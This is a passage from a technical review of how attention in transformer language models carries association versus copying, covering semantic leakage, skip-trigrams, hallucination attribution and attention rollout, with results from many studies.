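Some evidence also suggests that association has a limited range. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could answer questions about an item mentioned far back in a long document. When the question used the exact word that identified the item, Mistral-7B was right about nine times in ten at a distance of 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B did as well at 128,000. Other questions described the item without sharing any content word with the passage, such as a question about "the pet" when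 the passage was about "the cat". Every model tested answered these correctly at least nine times in ten at a distance of 1,000 tokens, but almost always failed at 32,000 and 128,000.

This result shows a limit on how far a related word can guide attention, but it is weaker evidence about what a head writes once it has found the passage. A question that contains "cat" may lead a head to a distant "cat", but the answer will usually be some other word. The result therefore makes it less likely that a loosely related word from 100 pages earlier explains a repetition, but it hardly affects the "doctor" example, where all the words are in one sentence.

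### Published versions of the argument

*Attention-based Memory Selection Recurrent Network for Language Modeling* (2016), which predates the transformer, gives an early account of attention to related words. It examined attention in ten Chinese and English sentences, chosen from those where its model had improved most over a standard network. Some large weights fell on an earlier mention of the same information. Others fell on words describing a cause when the model was predicting words related to its effect, or on a plural noun when it was predicting "are". Ten sentences selected this way cannot show how common each pattern is.

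Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, came closer to describing a mechanism. They studied translation models built from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The word a translation model writes usually does not appear in the input, so attention to an input word has to lead the model to write a different word. On their account, the model first learns from co-occurrence that an input word i corresponds to an output word o. It then learns to attend to i when o is the correct output.

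To test this, Snell and colleagues calculated how probable the correct output word would be if the model attended to only one input position. This probability plays much the same role as the gain in the "doctor" example. In three translation datasets, the position with the most attention ranked in the top 5% by this measure for 49% to 55% of output words, compared with about 7% by chance. So the model tended to attend most to the positions that would help most, although for about half of the words its most-attended position was outside the top 5%.

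More recent versions come from research on saving memory. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and deleting the less important ones reduces the memory needed for long texts. Copying tests offered a way to decide which heads should keep more keys and values. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, objected that such a test measures only retrieving and pasting, and that it gives nearly 70% of heads a score of zero. Their own test used questions that required some reasoning, such as working out whether John or Mary is younger before finding that person's favourite thing. It also counted a head's attention to any part of the correct answer, not just to the token being generated.

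The new scores raised Llama-3-8B's average result on six question-answering datasets from 30.4 to 32.0 with storage for 128 tokens per head. A model that kept everything scored 32.9. The improvement suggests that the copying test missed some useful heads. But Fu and colleagues changed both the questions and the scoring rule, so the comparison does not show how much each change helped.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) probably come closest to stating this point in *CompressKV*. They note that when a model generates "sandwich", it also attends to related tokens such as "eat" and "a thing", and that a test that counts only the top-ranked token may give no credit for this. They instead add up a head's attention over the whole inserted answer, which would credit "eat" if it is part of the answer, but not a related word elsewhere in the text. This sum still measures only attention, and Gema and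 colleagues prove that such scores cannot distinguish two heads that attend in the same way but write different things.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* makes a similar objection, that copying scores may miss heads involved in paraphrasing or in reasoning over relevant passages. It instead selects heads by how much attention they give to the relevant passage when the model processes the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods shared only 8 of their top 32 heads. Switching off the 32 heads chosen by the new method made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while switching off the 32 copying heads did much less damage. Heads with low copying scores can therefore be essential even when the task is to copy. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most in tasks that mainly require recall, but that other heads matter too in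 other tasks.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present a method that learns how far to trust each head's attention weights as a guide to influence. They note that any such method is limited because attention serves the whole predicted distribution, not just the word the program picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it has probably attended to words relevant to both. They add that attention weights miss interactions between tokens, as when "hospital" favours "doctor" only if "patient" is also present.

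Gema and colleagues give the fullest formal statement, and their three conditions for copying also predict where the older test should fail. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki" breaks the first condition because it does not write the token it attends to. Consistent with this prediction, the top head's copying score was 0.97 on a literal needle test but 0.03 on a benchmark where the model must infer the answer from the needle's meaning.

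## Do models learn such associations, and do they show in what models write?

In the "doctor" example, one head had a gain of 6 for reading "patient" and writing "doctor". A model's weights are random before training, so a gain like that must come from the training text. Mathematical work on small models shows how training could produce such a gain, and experiments on larger models test for its effects on what they write.

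### The first steps of training

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out which patterns in a text enter a transformer's weights first. Their model has attention layers, a residual stream and information about positions, but no feed-forward networks. Its vectors have one entry for every token in the vocabulary, so its main matrices are tables that link tokens to tokens. Early in training, these tables are combinations of three maps, all of which come from counting words in the text:

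- The next-token map, B, links a token to those that often come directly after it. Its entry for tokens i and j is P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i) / V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. In a collection of simple stories, B links "red" to "ball" and "truck".
- The interchangeability map, BᵀB, links tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy", "sad" and "excited".
- The context map, Φ, links a token to those that tend to appear anywhere before it, such as "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

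The derivation tracks how the weights change during gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the prediction error. The size of each adjustment depends on the learning rate, η. In the simplest case, every weight starts at zero, and starting from small random weights gives nearly the same result.

1. At first the model gives every token the same probability. Only the output matrix, which turns the final vector into logits, can change. The other matrices affect the prediction only through it, so while it is zero, changing them makes no difference. The error at each position is the token that actually came next minus the uniform guess, and averaging these errors over the text turns the output matrix into ηB. The model now predicts each token from the one before it.
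2. The value matrix can now change, because what it writes reaches the logits through B. The attention weights are still equal, so each head takes a plain average of the context so far. Gradient descent matches that average with the token that came next, which produces the context map. The value matrix becomes η²ΦᵀBᵀ.
3. The matrix that combines queries and keys moves last, because where a head attends has no effect until the head writes something. It becomes 2η⁴Q, where Q is high for a pair of tokens if reading one from the position of the other would help to predict what comes next. At a learning rate of 0.005, η⁴ is 40,000 times smaller than η², so at first this matrix barely moves.

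Leaving out constants, attention then adds the following to the logits:

attention weights × tokens in the context × Φᵀ × BᵀB

Suppose the context contains the token "pond". Multiplying by Φᵀ leads from "pond" to tokens that tend to follow it, such as "fish". Multiplying by BᵀB spreads the support to words that appear in the same places as "fish". A head that attends to "pond" therefore raises the logit of "fish". This is the association route, and the model learns it while its attention weights are still equal. Q depends on the same product, so the model then learns to attend most to the tokens whose contributions improve its predictions. Snell and colleagues described the same order of learning in their translation models, which learned word pairs before they learned attention.

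### How well the maps match real training

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the learned matrices with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. The theorem's bound guarantees a close match for only about five steps at these settings.

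A learning rate ten times higher took the model further from its starting point. All similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. (Guessing evenly among 3,000 words gives a loss of 8.01.) The researchers then removed the predicted part from one matrix at a time:

| Predicted part removed from | Loss |
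|---|---|
| nothing | 5.35 |
| one query-key matrix | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| one value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| the output matrix | 8.29 |

At this stage, the model relied heavily on the associations in its attention heads' outputs, but hardly at all on the predicted part of their attention patterns. Someone who studied only the attention weights would have missed most of what the model had learned.

A model with a loss of 5.35 is still a poor language model, so the researchers also tested Pythia-1.4B, a more realistic model with feed-forward networks. They calculated the predicted maps from a large collection of web pages. They could not read the model's matrices as tables of words, so they passed tokens through the model one at a time and compared the resulting patterns of similarity with the theory. Early in training, the match was very strong in almost every layer. The weights later drifted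 away from the maps, starting in the earlier layers. The comparison is good evidence about where associations come from, but it stops at step 512, so it shows little about how much of these maps a finished model retains.

### A task that copying cannot solve

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, studied a task in which the model must name a word given words associated with it. Each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts. The words in the context share most of their concepts with the answer. The answer itself doesn't appear there, except by chance in versions with random noise.

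In an invented example, three concepts (royal, female and adult) define eight words: king, queen, prince, princess, man, woman, boy and girl. Two words are neighbours if they differ in one concept, so the neighbours of "queen" are "king", "princess" and "woman".

Jiang and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can solve the task as accurately as desired if the context is long enough. In their construction the head attends equally to every position. Its value matrix does the rest, by adding to each word's logit whenever the head reads one of that word's neighbours. A word's logit is then the share of the context that consists of its neighbours. For the context "king princess woman", the results are:

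| Candidate | Neighbours | Share of the context |
|---|---|---|
| queen | king, princess, woman | 1.00 |
| man | king, woman, boy | 0.67 |
| girl | princess, woman, boy | 0.67 |
| prince | king, princess, boy | 0.67 |
| king, princess, woman, boy | none of them in this context | 0.00 |

The model writes "queen", and it still does when "queen" is added to the start of the context. Each position then has a weight of 0.25, and "queen" has a logit of 0.75, against 0.50 for its nearest rivals. The earlier "queen" raises only the logits of its neighbours, "king", "princess" and "woman". It receives a quarter of the attention, but its same-token contribution, the amount it adds to the logit of "queen", is zero.

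This is an extreme case, because the task never rewards copying, but trained models seem to find much the same solution. When the researchers replaced a trained model's value matrix with the constructed one, accuracy did not fall significantly. When they fixed the value matrix so that it left every vector unchanged, accuracy dropped for shorter contexts. They also proved that, under their assumptions, such a model must make some errors. The head also attended more to words from one half of the vocabulary when all the informative words came from that half.

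The same paper reports similar behaviour in ordinary language models. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but with "Chicago" if the prompt first says that the tower is not in Chicago. Some of this may be copying, since models tend to give a higher score to any word already in the prompt. But words close to a wrong answer could also push models towards it, such as "France" when the wrong answer was "French".

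### Skip-trigrams

The 2021 framework article in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls associations of this kind skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, written "A … B, then C", C becomes more likely when the current token is B and A appeared somewhere earlier. An example is "Bees … make, then honey".

In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, queries, keys and values are computed directly from the tokens' embeddings, so anyone with the weights can calculate how well the query of "make" matches the key of "bees", and how much reading "bees" adds to the logit of "honey". The article describes such a model as a collection of skip-trigrams and next-token pairs.

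When the head reads "bees", what it writes does not depend on the current token. If one head supports "honey" after "bees … make" and "sting" after "bees … can", it must also give some support to "sting" after "bees … make".

Skip-trigrams do not fully describe even this simple model. Attention weights sum to 1, so a token's effect depends on the rest of the context. Suppose a model has to learn four labelled reviews:

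- very good: praise
- very bad: complaint
- not good: complaint
- not bad: praise

At the colon, the model has to choose a label. Suppose each earlier word always added the same amount to the score of "praise" relative to "complaint". The amounts for "very" and "good" would have to add up to a positive number, and so would those for "not" and "bad", so the sum of all four would be positive. But the amounts for "very" and "bad" would have to add up to a negative number, and so would those for "not" and "good", which would make the same sum negative. No set of skip-trigrams can meet both requirements.

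One layer with two heads can solve the problem. If the review contains "not", the first head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to "good" or "bad" and writes the matching label. The second head does the same with "very", except that it writes the opposite label when it attends to "good" or "bad".

In "not good", the first head gives nearly all its attention to "not", which contributes nothing to either label. Yet deleting "not" would make the head write "praise". A word can therefore change the output by drawing attention away from another word, and the word's per-position contribution does not include this effect. The example shows that a one-layer model can work this way, but not that trained models often do.

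### Words with similar output vectors

Support can also spread between words when the final vector is converted to logits. If a head adds a vector δ to the final vector, the logit of every token z changes by u_z · δ, where u_z is the output vector of z. Suppose the output vector of "nurse" has length 1 and its dot product with the output vector of "doctor" is 0.4. A head that copies "nurse" by adding twice the "nurse" vector raises the logit of "nurse" by 2 and the logit of "doctor" by 0.8, even though the head has no specific link between the two words.

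Peng, An and Shang (2025), in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, looked for this kind of spill-over in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They divided the model's output vectors into 1,024 clusters, some grouping words by meaning, such as "wonder", "beautiful" and "amazing", and others grouping tokens by use, such as the capital letters. When a prompt asked for black and white animals, the model's top choice for the first token was "P", which leads to "Panda". "Q" ranked fourth, although hardly any right answer starts with it. The first tokens of "Raccoon" and "Skunk" ranked only 42nd and 43rd.

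The researchers then used 60 such prompts in 12 categories and examined the tokens that the model ranked 11th to 100th. Of the tokens that shared a cluster with one of the top ten, 64% led to a correct answer, compared with 71% of the rest. Yet the model ranked the tokens that shared a cluster higher, at an average of 53rd compared with 58th. These figures are averages of the 12 published category results. The difference in rank is small, but these tokens ranked higher in every category.

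Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence by training the model further on one correct first token at a time. The total probability of other tokens in its cluster rose by about 1 percentage point, while that of other correct answers fell by about 1 point. Some fall was likely because probabilities sum to 1 and the trained token was taking a larger share, but the other tokens in its cluster gained despite this.

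### Semantic leakage

If models learn links such as "koala" to "eucalyptus", the links should sometimes appear where they make no sense. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called this semantic leakage. GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", and gave a man who likes yellow the job of school bus driver. Leakage occurred even with idioms. When a prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking, the model continued the story to the next day by writing that she had hurt her ankle.

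The researchers wrote 109 prompts, each containing a concept that should be irrelevant to the answer. Each had a control prompt without the concept, such as "His favorite food is". They ran both prompts and measured which answer was closer in meaning to the concept:

- If the answer to the test prompt was closer, the pair scored 1.
- If the answer to the control prompt was closer, it scored 0.
- If the two were equally close, it scored 0.5.

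The average is the leak rate. A model that ignored the concept would score about 50%.

All 13 models scored above that, with averages between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Two annotators who did not know the study's purpose also judged a sample of answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's leak rate was 66.7% by their ratings, compared with 71% to 77% by the automatic measures. The annotators also found leakage when GPT-4o answered prompts in Chinese, Hebrew, or either language mixed with English.

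The leak rate measures how often an answer moves towards the concept, not how far it moves. It also comes from prompts the researchers wrote to provoke leakage, so a rate of 75% does not mean three quarters of a model's ordinary sentences contain leakage.

Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. For Llama 3 8B, one measure of leakage rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. Ren and Wang found the opposite for repeated words, where instruction-tuned models showed less priming than base models. Although the two studies used different models and tasks, their results suggest that association and literal repetition are at least partly separate effects.

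### Smaller models

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the original prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. The table gives leak rates in per cent for two measures of similarity.

| Model size | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
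| 0.5 billion | 69 | 78 | 61 | 61 |
| 1.5 billion | 75 | 79 | 72 | 70 |
| 3 billion | 83 | 74 | 77 | 80 |
| 7 billion | 75 | 81 | 73 | 66 |

The smallest model leaked least in three of the four columns, apparently because it often gave the same answer whatever colour the prompt mentioned. The 3-billion-parameter model scored high because it tended to repeat the concept itself, for example by putting tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. The leak rate does not distinguish this copying from association.

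Smilga also reports separate results for prompts where the answer was not supposed to be a colour, so copying is less expected. On these prompts, one measure rises from 65% for the smallest model to 88% for the largest, but the other stays between 70% and 74%. The evidence that leakage grows with model size is therefore weak, though there is much better evidence that it occurs in small models, since every average was above 50%.

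### When the concept belongs to someone else

A man who likes koalas might conceivably have an unusual interest in what they eat. Leakage could then come from an overdone attempt to build a picture of one person, and not from association between words. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation. They wrote 246 prompts about irrelevant concepts, each in three configurations:

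- The same person, with pronouns: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- The same person, with a name: "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- Two different people: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

The researchers gave the resulting 738 prompts to nine models, with 10 samples each at several temperatures. Every model still leaked when the concept belonged to someone else, and building a profile of Henry cannot explain an answer about Michael. Four of the nine leaked more in this case than when the concept belonged to the same person. Leakage is not necessarily an error in every sense, however, because writers usually mention details that belong together. A text that has mentioned koalas may be more likely to mention eucalyptus, regardless of who is eating.

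Chen and colleagues then tested gender stereotypes, using 124 concepts such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. In the direct version someone shopped at the store, and in the indirect version they only walked past it. Models described the person as female in 34.8% of answers after an indirect mention of a concept associated with women, compared with 14.2% after a neutral control sentence.

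For four base models, the researchers also looked at the probabilities of the very next token, before the model had written anything. They added up the probabilities of female words such as "She", P(F), and male words such as "He", P(M), and calculated:

shift = log [P(F) / P(M)] with the concept − log [P(F) / P(M)] with the control

They reversed the sign for concepts associated with men, so a positive shift always means a move towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 for direct mentions and 0.66 for indirect ones. If these are natural logarithms, shopping at the store multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2, and walking past it by about 1.9. The indirect shift followed the stereotype for 119 of the 124 concepts.

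This is the most useful leakage result for the question of attention, because it measures a single prediction step. It also connects leakage to co-occurrence, because the researchers checked their labels against GloVe, a set of word vectors built from co-occurrence counts, and the vectors gave the same gender for all 124 concepts. The controls were not perfect, since neutral concepts also moved the indirect predictions slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23.

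### Secret words

Copying can inflate a leak rate, as it did with the tangerine candles. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, avoided this problem by giving models a secret word, telling them not to mention it, and asking for a short story. No story contained the secret word, but a model whose secret was "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument and its bow.

A second model measured the effect by reading two stories and choosing which one came from a given secret. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second model was right 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models tested, and slightly less than 50% of the time for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With short jokes, its accuracy was close to chance, mainly because several models wrote the same stock joke whatever the secret was.

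Stronger instructions reversed the effect. When the researchers told models to avoid every theme connected with the secret, six of the seven scored well below 50%, meaning that the reader usually picked the wrong story. The secret was therefore still affecting the text. A model that had to hide "patience", for example, wrote about a man smashing a plate and speeding down a highway. By contrast, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that text written under an instruction to suppress a concept stayed closer in meaning to it than text from prompts that never mentioned it. The wording of the instruction may determine whether the text moves toward the concept or away from it.

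In another version, the model was prompted to focus on a decoy word instead. For Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. This pattern could come from competition for a limited amount of attention, or from the model simply following the instruction and writing its story about the decoy.

### From changed outputs to attention

All these experiments change the context and compare what the model writes. Associated context changes the output, so its influence must have passed through attention somewhere in the network. This doesn't establish that the model was attending to "koalas" when it wrote "eucalyptus", or that the attention weights on "koalas" would reveal the effect.

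The model could have got from "koalas" to "eucalyptus" by either the association route or the relay route. A head could also have brought over only the idea of a koala, and a feed-forward network could then have supplied the name of its food. All three would give the same answer and the same leak rate. Holtzman and West suggest that attending to a secret opens a channel for information, but the experiments described here measured what the models wrote, not their attention weights.

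Leakage shows that associated words can raise the score of a new word, but not how much they add to the score of a repeated word, which the model could also copy from earlier in the text.

### Hallucinations as competing associations

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, used a similar idea to explain false statements. A prompt contains many subsequences, which are sets of its tokens in their original order but not necessarily adjacent. Each may be associated with some outputs more than others. On this account, a model hallucinates when associations favouring a wrong answer outweigh those favouring the right one.

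In one of their examples, the model has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". A correct answer is Elvis Crespo, but Olmo-7B tended to name other singers. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because Elton John wrote music for the film. The added sentence contains the film's name, even though it denies a connection with the film.

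The researchers measure the association between an input subsequence s and an output o with an extension of PMI:

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears in the output, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output) ]

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all answers but 8% of answers to prompts that mention the film, Ψ would be the logarithm of 8. If the subsequences were independent, the log-probability of an output would be its general log-probability plus the sum of all the Ψ values for the prompt. Real subsequences overlap (every prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion"), so the sum is at best an approximation.

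Sun and colleagues also prove that transformer layers can store nearly independent vectors for many subsequences. The logit of a token y is then a sum over subsequences, where each term is a scaling factor times the effect of that subsequence's vector on y. This has the same form as the per-position contribution, where an attention weight multiplies a projection, but the head reads a combination of words instead of one word. The proof shows what a transformer can represent, and a trained model may do something else.

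To find the subsequence behind a particular hallucination, the researchers created 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar embeddings. They ran the model on the variants and recorded how often the false answer appeared when a given token was present. Starting from single tokens, they added one token at a time and kept the 20 combinations most strongly associated with the false answer at each stage.

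They tested the results by keeping half of the prompt's tokens, filling the gaps in four ways, and counting how often the same hallucination returned. For comparison, they did the same with tokens chosen by attention score and by other standard methods. The table gives averages over seven types of task.

| Model | Chosen by association | Chosen by attention scores | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
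| Llama-70B | 46.5% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| Olmo-7B | 42.5% | 24.0% | 27.5% |

For Llama-70B, the gap in percentage points was widest for questions about US senators, where the model repeated its false statement 42.9% of the time with tokens chosen by association and 1.1% of the time with tokens chosen by attention. Part of the advantage comes from the design, because the association method looks for tokens that reproduce the answer across many contexts, which is almost exactly what the test measures, while an attention score describes one context. The comparison shows that the most attended tokens are often not the ones that reproduce a false answer, but it does not rule out that attention carried the influence of the tokens that do.

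Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could also check where the associations came from. In a corpus of about 400 million documents, they calculated how often documents containing each trigger also contained the false answer paired with it. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger led the model to reproduce the answer. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between types of task, since certain tasks had high values for both. Even so, a false answer was generally easier to reproduce when it had often appeared in the same training documents as its trigger.

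## How does influence travel through intermediate words and layers?

A trigger word can make a false answer more likely even if the position that generates the answer barely attends to it. The trigger's influence can pass through the other words and several dozen layers between the two, by the relay route or the steering route.

### What a position holds after the first layer

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "nurse" also holds information from earlier words. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes this for models without feed-forward networks, where a position's vector is its starting embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads. From the second layer on, attention heads read vectors that already mix information from different words, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence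 of Position Bias in Transformers*.

An attention weight of 0.35 on "patient" in layer 20 therefore applies to a vector that started as "patient" and that 19 layers have since added to. Some of the vector's content may come from "hospital" or an earlier "doctor", and the weight doesn't show how much.

*Sightline* (2026) notes an exception to the rule that only attention moves information between positions. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions, so even a full record of a hybrid model's attention weights would miss some of that movement.

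### Relay changes the gain, steering changes the weight

A position's contribution is its attention weight times a gain. In the "doctor" example, a head put a weight of 0.20 on "nurse", where the gain for "doctor" was 4. Suppose the gain would have been 2.5 if the position of "nurse" had not received information from "hospital" in an earlier layer. That information then adds 0.20 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.30 to the logit of "doctor", but the formula counts all of it as the contribution of "nurse".

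Now suppose that "patient" raises the head's attention weight on the earlier "doctor" from 0.05 to 0.08. With a gain of 10, this also adds 0.30, which the formula attributes to "doctor".

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) splits a change in a head's output in the same way. If P holds the attention weights and V the value vectors, a small change in the input changes the output by

(δP)V + P(δV)

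The first term covers changes in where the head reads (steering), and the second covers changes in what it reads there (relay). The paper tested which term better predicted a model's responses in a task that depends on which items belong together. The steering term did better in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, with gaps in normalised squared error of 0.071 and 0.010, and the relay term did better in Llama 3.2, with a gap of 0.017. Neither route seems to dominate across models.

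*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested relays directly, using words that a model splits into several tokens and has to put back together. It paired runs where the model succeeded with runs where it failed, keeping the tokens at the intermediate positions the same. Copying the intermediate vectors from the failed run into the successful one made the result at the last position worse. Since the intermediate tokens were identical, the damage had to come from information those positions had read elsewhere. In five-token words, each position passed information on within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position.

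Within the same prompt, a model can pass information from some words through intermediate words and from others more directly. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) gave Gemma-9B descriptions of boxes and their contents, followed by a swap. Information from some words affected the answer mainly through positions after the swap. Information about the answer object, such as a sock, took a more direct route.

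### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention weights together. If each layer's weights describe one step, the product should describe the whole route.

Suppose a two-layer model with one head per layer reads "honey bees make" and writes "honey" again. The attention weights are invented:

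- In layer 1, "bees" gives 0.6 of its attention to "honey" and 0.4 to itself. "Honey" and "make" attend only to themselves.
- In layer 2, "make" gives 0.1 to "honey", 0.7 to "bees" and 0.2 to itself.

In the last layer, "honey" has the lowest weight of the three. But the position of "bees" had already taken 60% of its content from "honey". Adding up the paths from "make" back to "honey" gives

0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.52

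This puts "honey" first. However, the calculation assumes that attention replaces the vector at each position, when in fact a transformer adds attention's output to the vector already there (the residual connection). Abnar and Zuidema therefore average each layer's attention matrix equally with the identity matrix, which represents a vector staying where it is:

A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

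"Make" now gives 0.05 to "honey", 0.35 to "bees" and 0.60 to itself, while "bees" gives 0.3 to "honey" and 0.7 to itself. The result for "honey" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.155. The table also includes a case where the existing vector counts 100 times as much as what attention adds.

| Method | honey | bees | make | Rank of "honey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 3 |
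| Rollout without the residual | 0.520 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Rollout with an equal residual | 0.155 | 0.245 | 0.600 | 3 |
| Rollout with a residual of 100 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 3 |

The attention weights are the same in every row, so the answer depends on the residual assumption. In this example, "honey" overtakes "bees" only if attention supplies more than five sevenths (about 71%) of each layer's output.

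Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could pass from a word to the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. With an equal residual, up to 0.05 can pass from "honey" to "make" directly and up to 0.30 through "bees", for a total of 0.35. The total for "bees" is also 0.35, so attention flow ranks the two words equally.

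Both methods were tested on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". Replacing each word in turn with a blank showed how much that word affected the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between this effect and each measure of attention.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
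|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Attention weights were a good guide in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own word, but a poor one from the second layer on, as would be expected if information from different words mixes between layers. However, the results varied widely between sentences, and the methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that classified sentences by sentiment. On DistilBERT, no measure had an average correlation above 0.14 with gradient-based importance scores, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word's embedding.

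The six-layer model could also attend to later words, which a model that generates text cannot do. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour words near the start in a model that cannot attend to later words.

### How much does each layer keep?

In a 2025 paper on position bias, Wu, Wang and colleagues proved a strong version of that warning. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model has no residual connection, rollout converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. The proof assumes that the model's matrices stay within certain bounds. The convergence happens because every later position can draw on the first token, directly or through other positions, and softmax never reduces a weight to exactly zero. In a deep language model, rollout without a residual will therefore tend to rank the first token highest, whatever the text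 is about.

Giving the residual the same weight as attention doesn't solve the problem in a deep model. If each layer keeps half of the existing vector, only 0.5³⁶ of the original vector, or about one part in 69 billion, remains untouched after 36 layers.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) instead uses vector lengths to measure how much attention adds at each layer. It compares three versions of rollout with gradient-based measurements of each position's influence, across ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters and 30 combinations of model and dataset. The distance between the rollout and gradient profiles is 0 when they match and 1 when they sit at opposite ends of the text.

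| Residual assumption | Average distance | Distance for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Measured at each layer | 0.09 | 0.09 |

This is strong evidence against a fixed half, at least for deep language models. It's much weaker evidence that a corrected rollout can identify the word behind a particular output, because the profiles are averages over many texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues also deliberately removed as much of the effect of content as they could, since they were studying how influence depends on position in a text.

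Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, had already objected to the equal residual. They found that the vector at a position is typically about 100 times as long as what an attention layer adds to it. Their own measure, Influence, weights the two parts by length:

I(new) = (‖E‖ × I(E) + ‖U‖ × I(U)) / (‖E‖ + ‖U‖)

E is the existing vector, U is the vector attention adds, and ‖ ‖ means length. I starts at 1 for the words under study and 0 for all others, and I(U) is the attention-weighted average of I over the positions the layer reads. At a ratio of 100 to 1, "honey" gets the 0.001 in the last row of the rollout example.

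Silva and colleagues tested whether the measure predicted when Mistral-7B would succeed at three tasks. The table gives the probability that a success has a higher score than a failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Influence | Rollout | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a text in French | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Find a planted fact | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Write output in a set format (JSON) | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

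Influence did best on the first two tasks and about as well as plain attention weights on the third. Rollout scored far below 0.5 on two tasks, which means its values were usually higher when the model failed. Silva and colleagues explain that rollout rises as texts get longer, while models follow instructions less reliably in long texts. This also weakens the case for Influence, because if Influence falls with length, as they argue a good measure should, it could predict failure partly because it tracks length.

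Length is also a crude measure of importance. Much of a long residual vector may be the same in every context, and a short addition in the right direction can change the output from "wax" to "honey". Like attention weights, rollout and Influence give each context word a single score for all candidates.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information, not as a causal explanation. Rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. In models that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, they found that rollout's ranking of the measurements agreed only weakly overall with that of a standard gradient-based method.

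### Attention as a Markov chain

Rollout follows information from layer to layer. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a single attention matrix repeatedly. It treats the matrix as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each position is a state, and its attention weights are the probabilities of moving to each other position or staying put.

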